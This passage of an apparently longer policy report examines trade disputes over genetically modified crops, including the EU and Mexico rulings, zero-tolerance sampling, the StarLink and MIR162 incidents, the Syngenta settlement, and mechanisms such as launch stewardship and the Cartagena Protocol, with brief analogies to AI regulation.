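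The US complaint hasn't changed much. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), American officials again objected to undue delays and said the Commission had authorised only two products so far that year. They asked the EU to approve every product its food safety authority had finished assessing. They also said the two sides still hold biotech talks twice a year, most recently in early February.

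The EU's July reply, published by its diplomatic service (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026), shows how approvals now work. On 2 June the Commission authorised a GM soybean. The same day it put four more decisions to a committee of member governments, including one on a new maize and renewals for a soybean and a maize. The governments reached no qualified majority for or against, a result the EU calls "no opinion". The decision then passed to the Commission, which adopted all four on 29 June. In July the governments deadlocked again, over two more soybeans and another renewal.

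This procedure is slow and nobody defends it with much enthusiasm, but it has kept GM crops reaching European feed mills without national governments having to vote for them. The EU and the United States disagree about what the ruling requires. The EU holds that its approval system falls outside the ruling, while the United States treats each late approval as a continuing breach. After more than eighteen years, neither has asked a panel to settle the question.

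### Mexico's maize

Maize matters more to Mexico than any single crop does to Europe. Farmers there domesticated it thousands of years ago and still grow many native varieties. Wind carries maize pollen, so genes from a GM field can spread to neighbouring fields. In 2013 a court suspended permits for planting GM maize, and commercial planting has never begun. But Mexico imports a great deal of American maize, most of it genetically modified.

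On 31 December 2020 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador decreed that Mexico would stop using GM maize in food by the end of January 2024. After American protests he replaced the decree in February 2023. The new one banned GM maize in dough and tortillas and told government agencies to phase it out gradually in all other food and in animal feed, according to *United States Prevailed in USMCA Dispute Against Mexico on Genetically Modified Corn* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The phase-out no longer had a firm date.

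The tortilla ban affected little trade, since Mexico grows most of the white maize used in tortillas and imports yellow maize mainly for feed. The phase-out threatened more trade. Mexico is the biggest foreign buyer of American maize and bought $5.6 billion of it in 2024, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*. The United States took both measures to a USMCA panel on 17 August 2023.

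The USMCA panel ruled on 20 December 2024, and the United States won on all seven of its claims. The panel concluded in *Mexico — measures concerning genetically engineered corn* (2024) that Mexico had based its measures neither on international standards nor on a suitable risk assessment. The WTO panel had found the same fault in the European national bans eighteen years earlier. Mexico had 45 days to respond. According to the Mexican business site Opportimes, the country's economy ministry said that it disagreed with the ruling but would respect it, because the same system had earlier upheld a Mexican complaint about cars.

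In early February 2025 the ministry published an order that ended the legal effect of the disputed provisions of the 2023 decree and left the rest in place. On 17 March Mexico published an amendment to Articles 4 and 27 of its constitution. Article 4 now calls maize an element of national identity and requires that it be grown free of genetic modifications such as genes moved from another species (transgenes). The amendment did not conflict with the ruling, because the American complaint had concerned only the use of GM maize in food and feed. The restriction on growing GM maize had rested on a court order and a decree, and now only another constitutional amendment can remove it.

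The amendment could still lead to another dispute. It requires uses of GM maize other than planting to be evaluated so that they do not threaten biosafety, health or Mexico's "biocultural heritage". A future government could use that clause to restrict imports, but it would need the kind of risk assessment that the panel found missing.

It is hard to say how much the ruling itself influenced Mexico. In the same week that Mexico withdrew the measures, President Trump suspended for a month a 25% tariff on Mexican goods that he had ordered over migration and drugs. In December, before he took office, Mexico had promised to comply with the ruling, but he was already threatening tariffs. The threat gave Mexico a strong reason to drop measures that brought it little benefit.

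### What the losers gave up

In both disputes the losing side gave way on imports and kept its limits on planting. Mexico reached this outcome fifteen years after the EU, with a different culture and far less bargaining power, which suggests that it was not peculiar to the transatlantic relationship. In both cases exporters mostly wanted to sell grain, while opponents cared most about what grew in their own country's fields. The EU wrote its version of the compromise into law in 2015, when it gave member countries a legal way to refuse cultivation. Seed companies bear most of the cost, since they cannot sell GM seed to farmers who are barred from planting it, and neither dispute gave them any redress.

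Trade rulings can change a country's policy as well as its procedures. The European ruling changed only procedure, because the EU had only to take decisions that it was already starting to take. Mexico had to withdraw the substance of its policy, a ban on GM maize in the country's staple food, because it had no risk assessment to support the ban. Under this kind of law, a government can keep a strict rule if it does the scientific work and the work supports the rule. If its real objection is cultural or political, it has to find a form of the rule that the exporter does not object to.

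Size also made a difference. The EU has kept the United States waiting since 2008, while Mexico, which sends about four-fifths of its exports to the United States, gave up the contested measures within seven weeks of losing. The Mexican case is therefore only partly one of stable divergence, because the two countries' planting rules remain far apart but the United States got the rule it wanted on food and feed. Those who expect conflict can fairly reply that both disputes stayed calm because the loser always gave up what mattered most to the exporter. Rejected shipments caused a different kind of friction and cost traders a good deal.

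Some of the limits on these disputes are weaker now. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, has had too few members to work since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. It did so for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal. The EU and other members have set up a substitute among themselves, but the United States has not joined. If the United States brought the 2003 complaint today, the EU could block the ruling, and the United States would have more reason to impose tariffs on its own authority, without an arbitrator first limiting their size.

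AI would also fall under different trade law. The SPS Agreement covers dangers from food, pests and diseases, so it does not apply to most rules on AI models. Access to a hosted model is a service, and the WTO's agreement on services contains no general duty to base rules on a scientific risk assessment. A government with strict AI rules would therefore be harder to defeat in a legal dispute than Mexico was. An exporting government that expects to lose such a dispute may prefer to use other forms of pressure.

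## What happened when one country approved a crop and another had not

The rulings on Europe and Mexico dealt with policies that governments had chosen. Importing countries also turned GM cargoes away when no policy had changed, because a ship carried traces of an event that the exporting country had approved and the importing country had not. Economists call the gap between the two decisions asynchronous approval, and the traces low-level presence. Most importing countries apply zero tolerance, so any detectable amount of an unapproved event makes the whole shipment illegal.

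*The Impact of Asynchronous Approvals for Biotech Crops on Agricultural Sustainability* (Kalaitzandonakes, Giddings and colleagues, 2016) is the widest review of the evidence. CAST, an American agricultural science council, published it with funding from the US Department of Agriculture service that promotes American farm exports. Its figures come mostly from published studies and trade records. It covers the costs of late approvals but not any safety that importing countries may have gained by taking longer.

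### From the field to the ship

Drifting pollen can mix varieties before the harvest, and harvesting mixes them further because a combine never empties completely. *Combine Effects on Commingling and Residual Grain* (2007) measured how much grain stayed in different parts of the combine and how much of it came out with the first grain of the next crop.

The farmer then trucks the grain to a country elevator, a storage site where a belt of buckets lifts grain into tall bins. Trucks from many farms unload into the same few pits. The elevator that Ingles, Casada and colleagues (2006) studied in *Effects of Grain-Receiving System on Commingling in a Country Elevator* had three pits and a single bucket lift, so each load could pick up grain left by the one before. *Handling effects on commingling and residual grain in an elevator* describes an experiment in which researchers in the same Kansas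 town ran white maize through cleaned elevator equipment and then ran yellow maize through it, so any white kernels in the yellow maize had to be left over from the first run.

Trains and barges take the grain on to the ports, where exporters combine it again. Buyers of ordinary maize pay for a grade and do not care which farm it came from, so nobody has a reason to keep the loads apart. A ship with 60,000 tonnes of maize holds about 2,400 truckloads. If one truckload in 200 contained a particular variety, the ship would carry about twelve such loads, and the chance of it carrying none would be below one in 100,000.

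To keep varieties separate, an exporter must clean every truck, pit and conveyor between loads or reserve some of them for one kind of grain. Even the inspector's tools can carry stray kernels. *Sampling for the Detection of Biotech Grains* (2000), published by GIPSA, the agency that then inspected American grain, gives the example of ten GM kernels stuck in a sampling probe, which would make a two-kilogram sample of GM-free maize appear to be 0.15% GM.

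### What a sample can detect

Inspectors cannot grind up a whole cargo, so they test a sample. If a share *p* of the kernels is unapproved, a random sample of *n* kernels contains none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one kernel in 10,000 is unapproved, an inspector who samples 10,000 kernels, which weigh about three kilograms, has about a 63% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If one kernel in 1,000 is unapproved, a sample of 2,995 gives a 95% chance. That figure comes from GIPSA (2000), which rearranged the same formula to tell traders how many kernels to test.

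When inspectors test 10,000 kernels from each cargo and reject any cargo with a positive result, a cargo with one unapproved kernel in 10,000 still passes more than a third of the time. If the ship carries 60,000 tonnes, that is about 20 million unapproved kernels. An exporter might tolerate those odds for one cargo, but the risk of at least one rejection rises with each additional cargo, as the table shows.

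| Unapproved kernels | Chance that one shipment fails | Chance that ten shipments in a row all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 90% |

Even if only one kernel in 100,000 is unapproved, which would be very clean for bulk grain, the chance that 30 shipments all pass is only 5%. Testing before departure does not solve the problem, because a cargo with one unapproved kernel in 10,000 that passes at the American port still has a 63% chance of failing when an inspector takes a new sample in Rotterdam or Shanghai.

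Under zero tolerance, better testing hurts the exporter. A larger sample only raises the number of rejections, and because "zero" means no amount the laboratory can detect, the rule becomes stricter as tests improve, even though no official has changed it. Where a buyer accepts up to 0.1%, a larger sample helps both sides because it distinguishes more reliably between cargoes under and over the limit. GIPSA calculated that with a sample of 5,000 kernels, a cargo at 0.05% would fail less than 10% of the time and a cargo at 0.2% would pass less than 10% of the time.

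The formula assumes that the unapproved kernels are spread evenly, but real cargoes come in layers. *Sampling Plan and Test Protocol for the Semiquantitative Detection of Genetically Modified Canola* (Emslie, Whaites and colleagues, 2007) cites research on large soybean shipments in which the GM beans were not randomly distributed. Inspectors therefore take many small samples across the cargo. If they take too few, the result depends partly on where the probe goes in, which makes an already uncertain test less reliable.

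*The global pipeline of new GM crops* (2009), a report by the European Commission's own science service, also concludes that bulk trade cannot comply with a zero threshold. It describes a "destination risk" that arises because officials test for unauthorised material only at the port of arrival, when the seller can no longer cancel the shipment and can redirect it only at a high cost. Sellers may respond by charging more, selling to buyers who cause less trouble, or not selling at all.

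### StarLink, a failure of segregation inside the United States

The best-known case involved StarLink, an insect-resistant maize from the French company Aventis CropScience. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency licensed it for animal feed and industrial use only, withholding approval for human food because the maize's insecticidal protein might cause allergies. The United States therefore had to keep a crop it grew out of its own food supply.

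On 18 September 2000 the Washington Post reported traces of StarLink maize in taco shells, and companies recalled about 300 food products. Carter and Smith (2006), in *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare*, attribute the failure to keep the crop separate partly to farmers, some of whom said nobody had told them to do so. Aventis bought the maize back at a premium of 25 cents a bushel and gave up its licence in October.

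StarLink also became a problem of asynchronous approval, because Japan had not approved it for food or feed and South Korea had not approved it for any use. StarLink plantings peaked in 2000 at 350,000 acres, less than 1% of the American maize crop. Yet 67% of feed maize shipments bound for Japan between April and September 2000 tested positive. The share was 47% in the next six months and 15% in the six months after that. A cargo of food maize still tested positive in December 2002, more than two years after Aventis withdrew the product.

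Carter and Smith estimated the cost by comparing the price of maize with the price of sorghum, another feed grain. The two prices normally move together, so a lasting break in their ratio suggests that something affected only one market. They then forecast what maize would have cost if the old relationship had held. They estimated that StarLink lowered American maize prices by about 7% for at least a year. The break came in July 2000, two months before the newspaper story, which fits the Japanese test results. American maize sales to Japan fell by 1.3 million tonnes, or 8%, in 2001, though competition from South American and South African harvests also contributed.

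The episode shows how little an exporter can promise about keeping a crop out of its shipments. American regulators, the American food industry and a developer facing lawsuits all had reasons to keep StarLink separate, but it still got into most of the cargoes bound for one of the country's best customers.

### Feed, flax and dust

In 2006 European inspectors found Herculex, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had not yet approved, in American shipments of corn gluten feed, even though traders on both sides had worked together to keep it out. Corn gluten feed is what remains of maize after processors remove the starch, and European farmers fed it to cattle. According to Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, the trade fell from 200,000–250,000 tonnes a month to near zero for much of the next two years. No government had set out to end the trade, but a decade later it had still not recovered,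 except in Ireland. By one estimate, the disruption cost EU livestock farmers up to €1.6 billion.

The United States and Canada had approved Triffid flax when traces turned up in European bakery products in 2009. Economists estimated the cost at C$30 million for Canadian flax growers and €39 million for European food companies and consumers. Seven years later, Canadian flax exports were still less than half of what they had been, despite continued testing. The original finding may have been wrong, because no test was specific to Triffid and the levels laboratories reported were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under zero tolerance, an exporter can therefore lose a market over a false alarm, since even the smallest reported trace can count against it.

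Later that year, European ports quarantined several cargoes of American soybeans because inspectors had found dust in them from a GM maize that the EU had not approved. The dust probably came from equipment that had carried both crops. Neither the soybean farmers nor the company that had obtained approval for the soybeans could do anything about it.

Most incidents attract much less attention. When the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization surveyed its members in 2013, 35% of those that replied had found low-level presence in shipments, and most of the incidents had disrupted trade. Stein and Rodriguez Cerezo (2010) expected the problem to grow. They counted about 30 GM events on the market worldwide and forecast more than 120 by 2015, each of which could reach a port before the importing country had approved it. The forecast proved too high because new events in the main crops reached the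 market much more slowly than projected.

### MIR162 and the closing of the Chinese market

The largest disruption began with a maize that American regulators considered safe for every use. The Swiss company Syngenta had spent 15 years and more than $100 million on MIR162, a genetic modification that protects maize against earworms, armyworms and other pests. It sold the seed as Agrisure Viptera. Syngenta applied for Chinese approval in March 2010, and American regulators cleared the seed the same year. Farmers planted it in spring 2011, while China was still deciding.

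Syngenta had to choose whether to launch at home before a large foreign market had approved its product, as AI developers sometimes do. It argued that it needed only Canada's and Japan's approval before selling the seed, and that China was not a major buyer at the time of the launch. That was true in 2010, but Chinese imports grew quickly. Farmers later sued, and their *Producer and Non-Producer Plaintiffs' Consolidated Fourth Amended Class Action Master Complaint* alleged that Syngenta had refused to wait because its patent was running out and that its Chinese application was incomplete. When the grain company Bunge refused to accept Viptera maize to protect its sales to China, Syngenta sued Bunge.

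American shipments had included Viptera, a maize containing MIR162, since 2011, according to WATTAgNet's *China rejection of US corn cost companies $427 million*. This maize entered China without trouble until November 2013, when Chinese inspectors detected MIR162 and began to reject cargoes. Estimates of the rejected grain vary with the date and with what they include. Han and Garcia's *Relative Impact of StarLink and MIR162* (2015) gives more than 887,000 tonnes of maize, while DTN's *NGFA Tallies Cost of Unapproved Traits* (2014) gives 1.45 million tonnes. The US Department of Agriculture had expected China to buy 7 million tonnes of American maize in that marketing year, but exporters had shipped 1.23 million by late April 2014.

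Chinese officials gave the missing approval as their reason, but they may have had another. Han and Garcia point out that China was raising the price it guaranteed its own farmers while record harvests were pushing world prices down, so imported maize was undercutting a growing domestic stockpile. American traders at first saw proof of this motive in China's continued acceptance of distillers' grains, a feed made from the residue of ethanol production, which also contained traces of MIR162. But in the summer of 2014, as WGBH's *When China Spurns GMO Corn Imports, American Farmers Lose Billions* (2014) reported, China extended the ban to distillers' grains, and their price plunged.

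Zero tolerance makes the two explanations hard to separate. When almost every cargo breaks a rule, the government can choose when to enforce it, and an exporter cannot prove that the government chose the timing for commercial reasons. The same rule can therefore serve as a safety measure one year and a trade barrier the next, which is the best evidence in the crop record for the view that differing safety rules invite conflict.

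China ended the embargo in December 2014, almost five years after Syngenta applied for approval. By then Syngenta had launched a second seed, Duracade, which combined MIR162 with another event that China did not approve until 2017. Sales of distillers' grains recovered, but two years later American maize exports to China had almost ceased, though Chinese buyers had also found substitutes and China had plenty of its own maize.

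### What the embargo cost

The National Grain and Feed Association (NGFA), which represents American grain traders, published the most widely quoted estimate in April 2014. It put the losses of the maize, distillers' grains and soybean industries at between $1 billion and $2.9 billion. Exporters' lost sales and diverted cargoes made up only $427 million of this. Most of the rest came from an estimate that farmers were receiving 11 cents a bushel less for their maize, according to Brownfield Ag News' *Report discusses corn trade disruptions*. A small change in that figure changes the total a lot, because it applies to every bushel farmers sell. The association also forecast up to $3.4 billion in further losses for 2014–15 if Syngenta went ahead with Duracade, according to World Grain's *NGFA estimates big losses for grain industry*.

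Han and Garcia tested the price effect with Carter and Smith's method, using daily maize and sorghum prices from 1989 to 2015. Their first paper found that the MIR162 period produced the largest and longest break in the ratio between the two prices of any GM incident. It concluded that the break began with changes in American harvests and a proposed cut in the ethanol that fuel companies had to use, and that the embargo prolonged it. The following year, *GMO Contamination Price Effects in the U.S. Corn Market* (Han and Garcia, 2016) found that the break had appeared three months before China's first rejections, and concluded that domestic supply and demand had mainly caused the fall in prices.

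The method also fits MIR162 less well than it fitted StarLink. Chinese feed companies replaced American maize with American sorghum, which pushed up sorghum prices. The ratio of maize to sorghum prices would have fallen even if the embargo had not changed the price of maize. But *Impact of the Chinese embargo against MIR162 corn on Canadian corn producers* (Schmitz 2018) found that the embargo reduced the price Canadian farmers received. The evidence suggests that the embargo lowered maize prices for a while, but probably by less than the industry's higher figures imply.

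China paid as well. The economist behind the NGFA estimate told WGBH that Chinese buyers had to replace American maize with more expensive grain.

### Who paid for the gap

The United States did not take MIR162 to the WTO. Instead, American farmers and grain companies sued Syngenta, with thousands of suits filed from 2014 onward. Most came from farmers who had never planted Viptera, who argued that Syngenta had contaminated a shared supply and so lost them a market. Karnowski (2017) reported in *Syngenta settles US farmer lawsuits in China corn trade case* that Syngenta blamed larger market forces for the lower prices and said China should not have an effective veto over what American farmers plant.

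In June 2017 a federal jury awarded Kansas growers $217.7 million but refused punitive damages. That September, during a second trial in Minnesota, Syngenta agreed to settle nearly all the cases for $1.51 billion. Kansas grows about a tenth of American maize, so damages at the same rate nationwide would have been roughly $2.2 billion. The settlement was about 70% of that.

The judge who approved the settlement thought either side could have won. In its *Memorandum and Order* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas described "very close questions of fact" and said that a reasonable jury could have awarded nothing. Before the Syngenta litigation, no court had decided whether a company owes other farmers a duty of care when it sells a trait that its own country has approved. At least one court dismissed claims against Syngenta on the ground that it owed no such duty. Because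 the parties settled, no appeal court resolved the point.

At least $1.44 billion of the fund was for growers who had not planted Syngenta's seed, according to the University of Maryland's *Syngenta Announces $1.51 Billion Dollar Settlement to MIR162 Class Action Suit*. Growers who had planted it could receive at most $22.6 million in total, grain handlers $29.9 million and ethanol plants $19.5 million. The lawyers took a third of the fund, about $503 million. More than 650,000 people and businesses were eligible and 52% of them filed claims, so the average claim was worth about $3,000 after the lawyers' share but before other costs. Exporters such as Cargill and Archer Daniels Midland, whose ships China had turned back, were outside the settlement and continued their own suits.

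The settlement meant that an American seed buyer's choice of variety and a Swiss company's launch date depended in practice on a Chinese regulator's timetable. It also gave the injured farmers someone to pursue other than China, which may have eased the pressure on Washington to retaliate. Governments could not have relied on this, because it required a company that, like Syngenta, was identifiable, solvent and within reach of the farmers' courts.

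### The effect on trade and prices

De Faria and Wieck also compared their indices of approval gaps with past trade in cotton, maize and soybeans, and found that pairs of countries with wider gaps traded less. The gaps may not explain all of this association, since a government that wants to protect its farmers can both approve events slowly and discourage imports by other means. But the size and speed of the Herculex collapse show that a gap in approvals can stop trade by itself.

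Other economists have modelled what would happen if Europe lost its soybean suppliers. The EU grows little soy but feeds a great deal of it to pigs and chickens, and nearly all of its imports come from Brazil, Argentina and the United States. The European Commission's agriculture department modelled a loss of suppliers in 2007, and Henseler and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2013 with a model of the whole economy. In 2014 Kalaitzandonakes, Kaufman and Miller used a spatial equilibrium model, which calculates the prices at which every region's supply, demand and shipping costs balance. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues compare the results in their review.

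| Model | Suppliers the EU loses | Result in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Kalaitzandonakes, Kaufman and Miller | United States | Prices almost unchanged |
| Kalaitzandonakes, Kaufman and Miller | All three | Soybean and meal prices roughly triple |
| Commission's agriculture department | United States | Negligible price effect |
| Commission's agriculture department | United States and Argentina, for two years | Prices up 22.8% |
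| Commission's agriculture department | All three | Spending on feed up more than 600% |
| Henseler and colleagues | All three | Prices up 30%, net soybean imports down by more than a third |

In all the models, losing one supplier hardly changes the price. If Europe stopped buying American soybeans, Brazil and Argentina could send it more, and the United States could sell to their former customers. The results for losing all three suppliers differ widely, mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about how easily farmers could switch to other feed. In their worst case, the Commission's own economists found that EU pork production would fall by 35% and poultry by 44%, but they warned that this case exceeded the technical limits of their model. A later study for the same department assumed that substitutes were readily available and found falls of only 3–5%.

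The models help to explain why no importer has ever lost all three suppliers. A government can refuse one exporter's crop at little cost, but as more exporters plant the same event, refusing it becomes ruinous for the country's livestock farmers. The Commission therefore has a strong reason to keep authorising soybeans that member governments will not vote for. Refusing is harder for smaller or more concentrated markets. In a similar model of Mexico, which depends heavily on American maize, a disruption raises maize prices there by 9–20%. In another, a cut of only 10% in China's soybean imports raises Chinese soybean prices by 18%.

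Launch stewardship can prevent many of these incidents, but the delay also costs money. Kalaitzandonakes, Zahringer and Kruse estimated in 2015 that a three-year delay in new weedkiller-tolerant soybeans would cost producers and consumers worldwide about $20 billion over ten years because of worse weeds, smaller harvests and higher prices.

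## What kept the biotech split workable

Most GM grain reached foreign buyers without trouble, even where their rules differed from the seller's. The 75 governments that answered a 2013 survey by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reported 198 cases between 2002 and 2012 in which low levels of GM crops were found in traded food. The official in charge called the number "small relative to the millions of tonnes" traded every day, according to UN News' *Steady increase in incidents of genetically modified crops found in traded food*.

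Weak enforcement helped keep the split workable. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Survey finds increasing detection of GMOs in traded food* (2014) reported that 55 of 75 countries had zero tolerance for unauthorised GM crops, but 37 of the 75 had little or no capacity to detect them. Companies and governments also devised several arrangements that let trade continue despite the different rules.

### Holding back new seeds

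Launch stewardship, in which companies wait for import approvals before launching a new crop, probably did the most to keep the split workable. BIO, the American industry lobby, adopted a policy on it in May 2007, the year after the Herculex incident. *Product Launch Stewardship* asks each company to study how a new crop could disrupt trade and to consult grain handlers and processors before the launch. The policy does not bind BIO's members, partly because of antitrust law.

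The industry group CropLife Canada gives fuller instructions in *Best management practices for launching products of plant breeding innovations in Canada* (2021). The developer should identify the crop's main importing countries and the approval each requires. While those countries decide, it may grow the crop but should isolate the fields and clean the equipment. It should tell grain traders about its plans, ideally at least six months before it discusses first sales with seed retailers. If it wants to launch before an important market has approved the crop, it should plan how to keep the harvest separate, train seed dealers and explain the restrictions to farmers when they buy seed.

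Companies have reason to follow this voluntary advice, since Syngenta paid $1.51 billion to settle lawsuits after ignoring it. Grain companies can also refuse a crop. *The Legal and International Trade Implications of Regulatory Lags* (Phillipson and Smyth, 2016) recounts that Bunge turned away Syngenta's Viptera maize in 2010 until Japan and South Korea approved it. Bunge later refused the maize again because China had not approved it, and Syngenta sued. An American court declined to order Bunge to take the maize, and an appeal court agreed. But Syngenta said every other major grain company was accepting it, in which case Bunge could not keep it out of exports on its own.

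Soybean developers have waited for approval from small markets as well as large ones. DowDuPont held back Enlist E3, a soybean that tolerates three weedkillers, for years until China approved it in January 2019. The Philippines had still not approved it, and one of the soybean's backers expected no full launch that year, as Polansek (2019) reported in *China's approval of DowDuPont soy poses challenge to Bayer*. Six weeks later, with Philippine approval granted, DowDuPont's farm division, Corteva Agriscience (2019), announced the American launch. China had approved a Syngenta soybean the same week as Enlist E3, but it stayed off the market that year because the EU had not approved it, according to UT Crops' *Enlist Soybean Gains China Approval* (2019).

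The practice continued in October 2026, when Bayer was testing Vyconic, a soybean that tolerates five weedkillers, on American farms. Andrew Cottrell, who runs trials for the seed company Beck's Hybrids, said in AgriNews' *5-way herbicide-tolerant soybean in pipeline* (2026) that growers must destroy the grain from these trials because some markets have not approved it. He expected the soybean to go on sale in 2028.

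Developers lose sales while they wait for approval, and farmers in exporting countries go without the product. Howard Minigh, then head of the industry body CropLife International, complained to a US commission about China in *Testimony of Mr. Howard Minigh* (2018). China will not accept an application until the country of origin has approved the crop, which adds at least two years. The committee that reviews applications met at most twice a year, and for three products it had sent back questions five times. Ten products had spent an average of seven years and four months in the process. The companies had first applied between 2011 and 2013, so that average must include some of the wait for approval at home.

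Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues judged stewardship "at least partially successful" in limiting incidents while the gaps between countries' approvals widened. Stewardship suits seeds because a good trait can sell for more than a decade, whereas a frontier AI model would be obsolete long before a seven-year wait ended.

### Separate supply chains and small tolerances

Some buyers want grain with little or no GM content. Handlers supply it through identity preservation, keeping one kind of grain apart all the way from the field to the buyer. Phillipson and Smyth explain that grain contracts set a maximum share of impurities, such as 5% or 2%, and that each tonne costs more as the limit falls, so the importer pays for the added purity.

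Separate supply chains work when the rules allow some mixing. EU law, for example, does not require a label on food or feed that contains up to 0.9% of an approved GM crop by accident, and a careful supplier can stay below that. But separation cannot guarantee that a cargo contains no trace of an unapproved GM crop.

The EU made a small concession in 2011 on traces of unapproved GM material in feed. The European Commission's *Technical zero* explains that laboratories now treat 0.1% as the limit for some of this material, because official laboratories cannot reliably reproduce one another's results below that level. The rule applies to a GM event only if a non-EU country has authorised it and an EU application has been pending for more than three months, or if an earlier EU authorisation has expired.

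Even a limit this low makes a great difference to exporters. Suppose inspectors sampled 10,000 kernels and rejected a cargo only if more than ten of them, or 0.1%, were unapproved. If one kernel in 10,000 across the cargo was unapproved and the kernels were evenly mixed, the chance of rejection would be about one in 100 million, compared with 63% under zero tolerance. The EU gives up little by allowing this, and the concession gives developers a reason to apply for European approval early.

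But the rule does not cover food, so it would not have saved Canada's flax trade, which collapsed over traces in bakery products. Exporters also cannot always know whether a bulk cargo will end up as food or feed. Feed companies wanted a higher threshold, according to All About Feed's *EU permits GM material in feed*. In 2019 Canada was still asking the EU for a "pragmatic approach" to traces, according to *Unspoken SPS-Plus and SPS-Minus Aspirations*.

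### Relying on another country's safety review

Countries can also save time by using safety work that others have already done. In 2008 the food standards body Codex Alimentarius adopted a shortened review for traces of unapproved GM crops, set out in Annex 3 to its guideline on GM plants (reprinted in FAO's *Foods Derived from Modern Biotechnology*). The review applies only if the crop has passed a full food safety assessment in at least one country, and it is not meant for crops that the importing country has assessed and refused. It could therefore have covered MIR162 but not StarLink, which American regulators never approved as food.

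The review is shorter because each person eats very little of an unapproved crop when only a trace of it is mixed into bulk grain. Officials still examine where the new gene came from and whether the protein it produces resembles known toxins or allergens. They compare the plant's natural toxins with those of an ordinary variety mainly for foods that people eat whole, such as papayas, since someone could eat an entire unapproved fruit. FAO's *A platform for all* describes an online database where governments can find one another's assessments. The importing country's regulators pay for the review, which costs much less than a full one.

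The annex sets no threshold for trace amounts, covers only food safety, and lets each government decide whether to use it. The Philippines adopted it early, according to 3tres3's *Philippines* (2009). But in 2016 Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues still described zero tolerance as nearly universal, so the annex had changed little.

Mutual recognition goes further, because one country accepts another's safety assessment or approval in place of its own. According to Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, Vietnam was the first country to write such a policy for GM crops into national law. Vietnam accepts a crop for food or feed if at least five developed countries have approved it. This recognition is one-sided, since those countries do not have to accept Vietnam's decisions. The policy saves a small regulator most of the work but leaves it dependent on other countries' judgement.

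The largest importers have not agreed to rely on foreign approvals. China requires a crop to be approved abroad before its developer can apply, then repeats much of the testing in its own fields and laboratories. The EU could hardly accept American approvals when distrust of them was part of the dispute. Recognition therefore works best where it is least needed, between countries that already trust each other's regulators.

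Phillipson and Smyth suggest a compromise modelled on the Patent Cooperation Treaty, under which an inventor files one international application but each national patent office still decides for itself. Nobody has yet built such a system for GM crops.

### Importing what Europe does not grow

The EU's most important arrangement is to import GM crops in bulk and grow almost none. According to Allmark's *When Law Governs Science* (2025), GM maize covers less than 1% of the EU's maize area, and European farmers grow no GM soybeans. Allmark calls this inconsistent and says it undermines European plant breeders. The arrangement still makes political sense. Shoppers rarely notice the imports because EU law requires no GM label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Livestock farmers get cheap feed and exporters keep their market, while European farmers who want to plant GM crops lose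 the choice.

A 2015 EU directive made it easier for governments to keep GM crops out of their fields. While a crop's EU authorisation is pending or up for renewal, a government can ask the developer, through the Commission, to exclude its territory. If the developer refuses, the government may ban cultivation for reasons such as land use, town planning or social and economic effects, but those reasons may not contradict the EU's assessment of the environmental risks. By 2020, 19 member countries had opted out of growing GM crops, according to a US government count cited in *Unspoken SPS-Plus and SPS-Minus Aspirations*.

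A government's reasons for banning a GM crop matter legally, because earlier national bans failed at the WTO for lack of a proper risk assessment. A government that bans cultivation under the EU's 2015 directive does not have to claim that the crop is dangerous, which makes its ban harder to challenge under the WTO's SPS Agreement, though other trade rules still apply. The European Commission also proposed letting governments ban the sale and use of approved GM crops, but the proposal failed. A ban on use would have hurt American, Brazilian and Argentine exporters.

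### Whether the split lasted without a treaty

Two treaties covered trade in GM crops for most of the dispute. The WTO's SPS Agreement took effect in 1995 and the Cartagena Protocol in 2003. Neither requires countries to approve the same crops.

The Cartagena Protocol covers living GM organisms, including seeds and whole grain. Before the first shipment of a GM seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country, which decides based on a risk assessment, normally within 270 days. It may refuse if the science is uncertain. The rules are lighter for grain used for food, feed or processing. A country that approves such a crop at home must tell the others within 15 days through a database called the Biosafety Clearing-House, and importers then apply their own laws. Shipping documents must state that a cargo "may contain" living GM organisms. Governments may also consider social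 and economic effects when deciding on imports.

The Cartagena Protocol had 173 parties in 2024, according to *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important* by Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth. The United States, Argentina and Canada, which rank first, third and fourth among growers of GM crops, are not parties. The United States cannot join until it ratifies the parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity.

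Staying out made little practical difference to American exporters, who must obey the importing country's law either way. But it did weaken the Clearing-House, which Phillipson and Smyth consider a failure because most GM trade starts in countries outside it. Their claim that environmental groups turned it into a tool for stopping GM trade entirely is exaggerated, since the EU, China, Japan and Mexico all belong to the Protocol and import GM grain.

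Ludlow and colleagues blame the Protocol for discouraging farmers from growing GM crops. In their sample, 19 of 49 parties had adopted GM crops by 2019, compared with five of six non-parties. They acknowledge that this does not prove the Protocol was the cause. Countries wary of GM crops were probably more likely to join. The EU, for example, had stopped approving GM crops five years before the Protocol took effect.

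The WTO treaty mattered more, because it gave the United States a way to complain without imposing tariffs first. Countries therefore kept different biotech rules without a treaty on which crops are safe, but they did have a treaty governing how they could dispute those rules.

### Products delayed and products never made

The losses from this stability are hard to see because they are largely products that came late or never came. The best-known estimate is $20 billion for a three-year delay in new soybeans. U.S. Soy's *Regulatory delays have real costs to soy value chain consumers* gives the figure as nearly $19 billion, out of possible gains of up to $40 billion, so the delay would eliminate about half the benefit. Soybean growers' organisations helped develop the study, according to Seed World's *Soybean Stakeholders Monetize Biotech Approval Delays* (2015).

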